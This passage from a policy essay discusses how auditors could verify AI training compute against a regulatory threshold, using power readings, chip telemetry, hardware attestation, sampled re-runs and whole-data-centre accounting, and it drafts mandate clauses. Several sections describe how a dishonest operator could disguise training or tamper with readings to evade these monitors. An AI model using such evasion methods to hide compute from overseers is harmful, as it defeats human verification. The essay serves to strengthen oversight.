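In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimated the total power used for Olmo 3, a family of open models, from the power drawn by the GPUs. They measured GPU power several times a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 to account for the building. An auditor reading a site meter would instead divide by the product, about 2.1, to estimate GPU power. But the 1.74 is a general estimate from Epoch AI, and another data centre's factor could easily differ by 10%.

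Suppose the auditor knows the energy to within 5%, the site factor to within 10%, the power per chip to within 15% and utilisation to within 25%. If the errors are independent, they combine roughly like this:

√(5² + 10² + 15² + 25²) ≈ 31%

The combined error is about as wide as the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines, so an estimate like this could expose a large misstatement but not settle a close case. Knowing utilisation to within 5% would reduce the combined error to 19%. However, if all four errors pushed the estimate in the same direction, the original estimate could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.7 times the result with the correct inputs.

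Of the two large errors, the one in power per chip is easier to reduce. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) measured servers that each hold eight H100s and found that even demanding training drew on average no more than 76% of the rated 10.2 kilowatts. An auditor who divided the energy by the rated power would therefore undercount the hours by at least 24%. Their model, fitted to the number of operations, predicted power with an average error of 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for methods based on rated power. But an auditor would have to work backwards from power to operations, which could make the error larger because a server draws a lot of power even when it does little arithmetic.

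### Energy that didn't go into the final model

An electricity meter also records energy used for work that a compute rule may exclude. K2, a 65-billion-parameter open model, had sudden jumps in its training error, and its developers spent an extra 30 days dealing with them. *LLM360 K2* (2025) puts the energy for this at 129.3 MWh, on top of 430.8 MWh for the main pre-training. An auditor who couldn't separate the two would overstate the energy for the main pre-training by 30%.

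Research and development can use far more compute than the final training runs. Morrison and colleagues found that 82.2% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went into experiments, failed runs and other development. The final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million hours, so an auditor who attributed all the hours to the released models would overestimate their training compute by a factor of more than five. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the Swiss model's successor, reports about 2 million GPU-hours logged for the main training stages and 9 million allocated to the project, which is a similar gap.

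Even within a final run, chips do very different amounts of work in an hour. During the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3's reasoning models, the GPUs generating answers drew about 600 watts each, while those updating the model drew 130 to 220 watts because they were idle about three-quarters of the time. A single utilisation average would be badly wrong for both groups, so the auditor needs a log of what each group was doing.

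### How much hidden work a power meter can exclude

A more direct conversion would skip the chip-hours and divide the total energy by the energy used per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. For 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, mostly depending on the numbers being multiplied. Across number formats, it varied by a factor of 13.5. These tests used isolated calculations rather than whole training runs, but they show why one energy reading can fit very different operation counts.

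Kimpson and colleagues then asked how much undeclared computing a power reading would fail to rule out if the operator were trying to deceive the verifier. For a verifier who knows only the power and the number format of the declared work, the worst case is between 41% and 116% of what the chip could do in the same period, so power alone is weak evidence against a dishonest operator. The figure can exceed 100% because chips can do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind.

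The limit falls to 5.9% under the much stronger assumptions that the verifier re-runs the declared work on similar hardware, knows the clock speed of the original chips, and can assume what kind of work might be hidden. The re-run looks promising, since further A100s gave results within 2% to 3% of each other. But no deployable method yet lets a verifier observe the clock speed independently, and the re-run adds almost nothing without that information. The study also covers only single chips, so its percentages may not apply to a data centre.

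### Counters, and the type of work a chip is doing

AI chips already report their power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine such readings, recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of other work.

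A classifier can tighten the upper bound from a cloud bill, although it doesn't count operations. Suppose a developer rented 5 million chip-hours and used 1 million of them for training. At those error rates, the classifier would label about 1.1 million hours as training. That total would still include experimental training runs, because they look like any other training.

The readings' weak point is their independence, because they pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware will prevent tampering, but according to Kimpson and colleagues, the secure connections and firmware this requires don't exist yet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise says that chips would need on-chip meters for clock cycles or other signs of activity. Clock cycles would still have to be converted into operations.

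An auditor can avoid relying on the chip's software by clamping a probe around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one H200, a newer NVIDIA chip, and took 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their classifier separated training, inference (using a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. When researchers disguised training, the detection rate fell below 50% in the hardest cases, both in this study and in Rahman and Tajdari's. An additional test largely restored detection in Gargiulo and Kulp's study.

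*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses another approach that suits an audit better. Its monitor is trained to recognize the declared work, rather than forbidden work, and raises an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but the calculation shows that a good result on a single chip is far from a working audit.

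The monitor also depends on an accurate first recording of the declared work. If that recording is bad, the monitor can fail without warning. Kimpson suggests running known training on the chip to see whether the monitor reacts, but this test doesn't expose every kind of bad recording. An American rule similarly requires chimney monitors to be tested against a reference measurement.

Ideally, an auditor could monitor a whole data centre with a single meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines that possibility, but with power data from a mathematical model rather than a real site.

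### Reports signed by the hardware

If a chip could sign its own report, an auditor wouldn't have to trust the developer's software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips would start up only in a way that reveals any tampering. The developer would label each workload as training or inference and state where the model and data are in memory. Trusted system software would check the workload, and the hardware would certify the result.

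The auditor would then have to trust the company that designed the chip and assume that nobody had broken its security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that hardware vendors' earlier attempts at such security had exploitable vulnerabilities. A signature also proves only where a report came from. If the approved software counts operations with a formula that misses some of them, the chip will sign the wrong total.

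### Re-running part of the training

Shavit's snapshots, each a copy of the model's weights at one moment, would let an auditor repeat parts of the training. The auditor starts from one snapshot, trains on the recorded data using the recorded procedure, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. If the developer left some of the data out of the record, the result shouldn't match. Small differences may appear even when the developer is honest, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

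An auditor can calculate training compute by repeating some segments of the run, working out the operations in each, and scaling up to the total number of segments. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If the developer saved enough snapshots to divide the run into 1,000 equal segments, repeating ten would take about 70,000 H100-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, this would cost $210,000, or 1% of the computing cost of the original run.

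Ten segments may be too few. If the developer misreported a tenth of all segments, a random sample of ten would include none of the false ones 35% of the time. Sampling 30 lowers that chance to 4% and raises the cost to $630,000. The auditor must also check that the first segment started from random weights, since otherwise the records would leave out earlier training.

Re-running could also provide the reference method that compute measurement lacks. Rahman and Tajdari report that Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that reads detailed performance counters, makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long. That is too slow for a three-month training run, but a training step that normally takes ten seconds would take at most nine minutes, on a machine the auditor controls. A regulator could use the resulting counts to check how accurate the approved formula is for different kinds of model.

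Shavit's full system is still a design, and Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for it wasn't available. The measured progress described here has come mainly from recognising workloads by their power draw and other readings. Kimpson and colleagues point out that methods of proving that a training run took place also depend on the operator's cooperation.

### Judging compute from performance

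A regulator could also infer a model's training compute from its performance. A language model's error in predicting text tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows, and Erben and colleagues suggest using this curve to estimate compute from the error. The regulator needs only access to the model, so it could also use this method to find models that developers never reported.

The curve is too flat to give a precise estimate of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. If the regulator's measure of that error is off by 1%, its estimate of compute is off by about 22%, and if the measure is off by 3%, the estimate is off by about 81%. Ordinary test scores are even less direct evidence of compute. According to Erben and colleagues, compute is only weakly related to average scores across many tasks and does not reliably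 predict the score on any single task.

Estimating training compute from a model's scores is the method most like a carbon baseline, since it compares a developer with others instead of measuring what the developer did. A team with unusually good data or a more efficient design could appear to have under-reported its compute. Erben and colleagues sensibly propose using surprising scores as a reason to investigate further.

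### Trade secrets and access

The most informative checks tend to require the most sensitive material. Re-running segments of training requires the weights, training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The auditor could re-run them on isolated machines at the developer's site, but would then need a way to verify that those machines were trustworthy.

Billing records and power readings reveal much less, though cloud companies may still resist breaking client confidentiality. But researchers have used very detailed power or magnetic recordings to work out a model's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to need physical access to the chips and probably continuous on-site monitoring. For a developer far below the threshold, a cloud bill would be cheaper and less intrusive, and might be enough.

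### Showing that there were no other runs

Even a perfect re-run of every declared model would not reveal models the developer didn't declare. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to check for these, called compute accounting. The developer provides verified records of everything its data centres ran, and the total has to match their capacity. If the records account for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for an undeclared training run above the threshold.

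The accounting has to be nearly complete. A company with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would need 7 million of them, or 4%. The unexplained share of chip-hours would therefore have to stay below 4%, or below 0.8% for a company with 100,000 chips. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, interruptions and other lost time took up to 10% of the schedule, so the auditor would need evidence that chips reported as idle were actually idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this kind of argument "non-trivial" for most methods of classifying workloads.

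One alternative is to make some chips unsuitable for large-scale training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run models for users but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. An inspector would check the cables without needing to see any code. But the company could no longer switch those chips between serving users and training, which would be expensive for a developer that does so now.

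None of these methods works for chips the auditor doesn't know about. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators map large clusters using public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images or other intelligence. Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks identify customers under money-laundering rules.

An American order, which the government rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass the EU threshold in three days. A cluster a tenth as large would take a month, and companies would not have had to report it under the American order.

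## How to write an audit mandate that requires accuracy

Better ways to measure training compute won't change audits unless a law or contract requires auditors to use them. Financial auditors' rules for checking estimates are a good source of wording for that requirement.

### Three ways to audit an estimate

Two standards set out how to audit estimates in company accounts. One is IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The American equivalent is PCAOB's *AS 2501*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Both let the auditor use one or more of three approaches:

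1. Test how the company made the estimate, including its method, data and assumptions.
2. Develop an independent estimate and compare the two.
3. Compare the estimate with later events.

Suppose a company estimates in December that its customers will fail to pay $5 million. An auditor could check the spreadsheet, make a separate forecast from the payment history, or wait until March and see who has paid. Applied to training compute, the approaches differ in which errors they can expose:

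| Approach | What a compute auditor would do | Application error | Input error | Method error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the process | Check the model's size, the token count and the arithmetic | Yes | Only if the records reveal it | No |
| Independent estimate | Count operations from chip records and sampled re-runs | Yes | Yes, if the data come from elsewhere | Yes, if the method is different |
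| Later events | Compare a forecast made before training with operations recorded during it | Yes | Yes, if the records are sound | Yes |

The answer in the table is "no" because an auditor who tests the process would need a second figure to find out how many operations a formula misses. Under AS 2501, such auditors are supposed to consider whether the method is appropriate as well as permitted, so a good one might suspect that some operations are missing. But most auditors will accept a formula as appropriate if the law prescribes it.

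An independent estimate can also rely on the company's own method. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff guide for auditors of smaller companies, gives the example of an auditor who keeps the company's method but changes the assumptions. An auditor who did this with the architecture-based formula would catch a false token count but miss every operation the formula leaves out. So a mandate has to require a different method, too.

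EU developers have to estimate total training compute before training starts, so an auditor could later compare the estimate with the compute actually used. The auditor would need to allow for changes of plan, such as an extra month of training. This check wouldn't work for a forest's baseline, because nothing that happens later can reveal it.

### What auditors do when they can choose

The interviews about complex estimates showed that auditors usually test the process when they can choose. *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2014) linked this habit to auditors failing to notice when an estimate conflicted with the company's other data.

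When the PCAOB rewrote its standard in 2018, two commenters wanted auditors to develop an independent estimate as well as test the company's process. The PCAOB continued to let auditors choose their approach, partly because some estimates depend on internal data or a custom model, and the auditor may have no reasonable alternative. That argument is reasonable for sales forecasts but weaker for compute, because cloud companies and electricity suppliers keep their own records.

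The rewrite seems to have helped only somewhat. About a third of audit firms said that the new requirements on estimates and specialists had improved their practice, according to the Journal of Accountancy, while others reported limited effects. In 2025 PCAOB staff were still finding auditors of smaller companies who tested important assumptions only by asking questions or redoing the calculations. Some hadn't evaluated the method at all. The staff gave no figures for how common these failings were.

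If management still hasn't dealt adequately with the uncertainty in its estimate after the auditor asks it to do more, the IAASB's international standard requires the auditor to develop a separate figure or range where practicable. A compute rule could use a simpler trigger and require an independent estimate whenever the reported total is close to the threshold.

### When following the rules was not enough

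Accountants can't always defend misleading accounts by showing that they followed professional standards. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the convictions of three accountants who had certified the accounts of Continental Vending Machine Corporation. Continental had lent about $3.5 million to an affiliate, Valley. Valley had lent roughly the same amount to Harold Roth, Continental's president, who couldn't repay it.

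The accounts disclosed the loan to Valley and described it as secured by marketable securities. They didn't mention Roth's debt or that about 80% of the securities were Continental's own shares and bonds. The auditors valued the securities at almost $3 million. Ten days later, the securities were worth $395,000.

Eight eminent accountants testified that, apart from one error, the disclosure was consistent with accepted principles. (The auditors had subtracted about $1 million that Continental owed Valley, which couldn't be set against the loan.) But the trial judge told the jury that the "critical test" was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. Following professional standards could be persuasive evidence of good faith, but not necessarily conclusive. The appeal court upheld the convictions.

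*Simon* doesn't oblige anyone to look for errors in a method, because the government had to prove that the accountants knew the accounts were misleading and meant to mislead. But the case does show that the wording of an auditor's opinion matters. The phrase "fairly presented" gave the jury something to test besides compliance. If a compute auditor certified only that a developer had applied the formula, that statement would be true however wrong the total was.

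A certifier may also have reason to suspect a problem without knowing about it. Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* describes the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, who received breast implants in Germany in 2008. Two years later, the French authorities found that the manufacturer had been using industrial silicone. The manufacturer became insolvent, so Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which the manufacturer had appointed to audit its quality system.

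The CJEU, the EU's highest court, decided in 2017 that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But it had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Palmer and Campbell note in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that the court saw the certifier's role as protecting end users, but left national courts to decide whether those users could sue the certifier.

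The problem with this rule is that certifiers who examine less will have less evidence to act on. Schmitt argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the wrong silicone, but TÜV had no general duty to read them. The EU's newer medical devices regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* considers the case's consequences for private certification in EU law, and the same questions would apply to private compute auditors.

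Nuclear inspectors also had to look for things nobody had reported. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked that the nuclear material a country had declared was where its records put it. Iraq passed these checks while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors discovered the programme only after the Gulf War.

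The IAEA then began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, but laboratory analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement adopted in 1997, gave inspectors more information and access to more places. Countries can refuse to sign it, and even a thorough search can't prove that nothing is left to find. The IAEA therefore reports only that it has found no indication of undeclared material, and an auditor looking for undeclared training runs could sensibly word its findings the same way.

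### Nine clauses

An accuracy mandate for training compute could include these clauses:

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The auditor states whether the operations that the rule counts came to less than 10^25 |
| Tolerance and doubt | The auditor gives a range with a 95% chance of containing the total. If the range reaches the threshold, the model counts as over it |
| Independent estimate | The auditor uses a different method from the developer's and data from other sources wherever they exist |
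| Original records | The developer keeps job records, chip logs and saved weights, and lets the auditor inspect them directly |
| Completeness | The auditor looks for any unexplained block of chip time large enough to change the result |
| Re-checks | A second auditor repeats part of the work for every model near the threshold and a random sample of the rest |
| Appointment and pay | The regulator assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee from a fund that developers finance |
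| Faults in the method | The auditor reports evidence that an approved method is wrong, even if the developer followed it |
| Liability | The auditor pays for negligent errors up to a multiple of the fee, and without limit for knowingly false opinions |

Defining the quantity stops an auditor from treating the formula's answer as the truth. Most of the work would fall to the regulator, which would have to settle details such as whether steps repeated after a crash count. The best objection is that some of the EU's exclusions depend on why the developer ran a computation, which an auditor can't measure. But the auditor could at least report the total with and without the disputed operations. If both totals are on the same side of the threshold, nobody needs to resolve the dispute.

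The clause on doubt gives developers a reason to keep good records, much like the American rule that makes power plants report unfavourable values for missing data. The burden falls mostly on honest developers just below the threshold, who could fairly complain that a regulator normally has to prove that a duty applies, and that they shouldn't suffer because an auditor measured badly. That objection is serious if the consequence is a fine, but much less so if the developer only has to notify the regulator and can reverse the result with better evidence.

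Requiring an independent estimate is the main defence against method error. Its main cost is the computing time for re-running samples, which could come to several hundred thousand dollars for a large run. The auditor's figure could also be less accurate than the developer's. For example, an estimate from a site's electricity meter might be off by 30%, while the developer has detailed logs. A gap between the two figures should therefore lead to an investigation, rather than automatic acceptance of the auditor's figure.

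Access to original records makes it harder for a developer to support a false figure with a false summary. Storing these records is cheap compared with training, but keeping them secure is not. An auditor who leaked a model's weights could do far more damage than an inaccurate compute figure would. Auditors should therefore read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, and only when a model is close enough to the threshold to justify it.

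The completeness clause takes the most work to check, because the auditor has to account for a company's other computing to verify one model. The wording above limits the search to blocks that could change the result, since a developer might reasonably object that nobody can prove there were no other runs. For a reported total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the missing work would have to be at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The auditor can ignore gaps well below that size, provided they don't add up to it.

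Re-checks involve paying a second auditor to repeat part of the audit, so that auditors are more careful. Gujarat's experience suggests that they work, at least when auditors are also assigned and paid independently. But two auditors using the same bad formula will get the same wrong answer, so the second should use different evidence, such as power readings if the first relied on job logs.

If the regulator assigns and pays the auditor, the developer can't reward lenient auditors with more work. The regulator has to run the fund that pays for audits and set a fee that covers a proper one. In a small field, a random draw might select an auditor who doesn't understand the developer's systems.

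Requiring auditors to report faults in the method would let one audit improve all later ones. Reporting takes the auditor little extra work, but it is useful only if the regulator has to reply, say within 90 days. Developers could object that they relied on an approved method and that constant challenges would leave every figure provisional. The regulator can meet most of this objection by correcting the method for future estimates and not punishing anyone who used the old one properly.

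Liability gives the auditor a financial reason to do all of this well. Insuring against it would raise the audit fee, and auditors might leave the market if one mistake could ruin them, so the proposed wording caps what they pay for negligence. If the cap were very low, auditors would treat the payments as a business expense. For carbon verifiers, ICVCM's working group recommended a graduated response to mistakes, from minor technical errors to serious misstatements.

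### An audit of 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer reports training compute of 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens. A conformity auditor confirms both numbers and applies the approved formula:

6 × 100 billion × 13.3 trillion ≈ 8 × 10^24

The calculation is right and the result is below 10^25, so the audit passes.

The EU's 30% margin would allow a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The auditor could therefore certify that the estimate was within the margin and still not know whether the developer had to notify. (At a reported 7.6 × 10^24, the same margin would reach only 9.9 × 10^24, and the problem would disappear.)

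An accuracy auditor might start with the cloud company's bill. Suppose it shows 7.5 million H100-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed 2.67 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, and at 20% to 60% utilisation they would have performed between 5.3 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25. The auditor needs better evidence, so they ask for the job records and re-run samples of the training. Suppose this lets them measure recorded work to within 10%, with 95% confidence. Here are four possible results:

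| Evidence | Auditor's calculation (10^24 FLOP) | Range (10^24 FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill only | 26.7 × 20% to 60% | 5.3 to 16 | Unresolved |
| Complete records, with a small omission | 8.0 + 0.4 for attention = 8.4 | 7.6 to 9.2 | Below the threshold |
| Complete records, with a large omission | 8.4 + 3.2 for unpublished synthetic data = 11.6 | 10.4 to 12.8 | Above the threshold |
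| Logs missing for 1.5 million chip-hours | 6.7 recorded, plus 0 to 5.3 for the missing hours | 6.0 to 12.7 | Unresolved |

In the third case, the developer had used an older model with 400 billion parameters to generate 4 trillion tokens of training data. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The cloud bill alone wouldn't have revealed this, because the bill is consistent with a total of 11.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 43% of their peak speed.

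When logs are missing, the true total may well be 8.4 × 10^24, but the auditor can't prove it. The range reaches the threshold, so under the clause on doubt the model counts as over it. If the developer could prove from power readings that the chips averaged no more than 40% of peak speed during the missing hours, the upper end of the range would fall to 9.5 × 10^24, and the auditor could clear the model.

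The mandate also has to define "within 10%". In the table, it means a 95% range. If it meant one standard deviation and the errors followed a bell curve, an estimate of 9 × 10^24 would leave about a 13% chance that the true total was above the threshold, even though adding 10% to the estimate gives only 9.9 × 10^24.

### The case for keeping conformity audits

Conformity audits have advantages for developers. Before spending anything, a developer can multiply a planned model size by a planned amount of data and know which duties will apply. Under an accuracy rule, it might discover months later that an unusual design or poor logs had put it over the threshold. A fixed formula also makes companies' figures comparable, and auditors can get insurance more easily when their task is to check documents and arithmetic.

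As with carbon methodologies, the regulator can correct a bad formula once for everyone. The European Commission has said it will review and update its guidelines as technology develops. An auditor who notices that the formula misses long-context training can correct only one developer's figure, which might put that developer at a disadvantage to rivals whose auditors didn't notice.

These are all good reasons to have an official method, but the argument for central correction is weaker than it seems, because the regulator first has to learn that the method is wrong. If every auditor checks only conformity, no report will contain evidence against the method. The regulator could commission its own studies, but it would need much the same records and measurements as an accuracy auditor.

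Predictability matters mostly for penalties. A regulator can promise not to fine developers who followed the approved method in good faith, but still require them to notify and manage the risks once better evidence shows that their model exceeds the threshold. Developers would know in advance how to avoid fines, but not always which duties they would have.

### Two opinions in one report

Proposals for auditing AI developers already include audits of both conformity and accuracy. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers having outsiders assess whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is a conformity audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and also evaluate their practices against standards. Both papers are mainly about safety practices,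 but a compute audit could also combine the two tasks.

The auditor would sign one opinion on whether the developer followed the approved method and another on whether the total was below the threshold. The combination would tell the regulator what to do:

| Followed the method? | Reported on the right side of the threshold? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing further |
| Yes | No | The developer takes on the correct duties without a fine, and the regulator examines the method |
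| No | Yes | The developer corrects its calculation or records |
| No | No | The developer takes on the correct duties and may face a penalty |

The second row matters most, because an audit that checked only conformity would put that developer in the first row. In the 8 × 10^24 example, the developer would belong in the last row if it left out synthetic data that the rule told it to count, and in the second row if the approved formula did not include that data.

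Auditors of large American companies already sign separate opinions on the accounts and on the internal controls behind them. A company with weak controls can still get a clean opinion on its accounts if the auditor does enough extra work to check the figures. Users of the accounts seem able to cope with two opinions that differ.

Auditors might check only procedural conformity, which is cheaper, and decline to give an opinion on accuracy. The mandate should allow this, since evidence is sometimes missing, but it should require auditors who decline to explain what they tried and what evidence they lacked. Near the threshold, declining should have the same effect as an unresolved range. Far below it, a cloud bill may support an opinion on accuracy at little cost, so auditors would seldom have a reason to decline.

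A carbon verifier could use the same form, but would often have to leave part of the second opinion blank. The verifier could attest that the trees are standing and the measurements are right, then state that they have no opinion on how many trees would have been lost without the project. Developers wouldn't like having that statement on their credits, but buyers would understand much better what they were buying.
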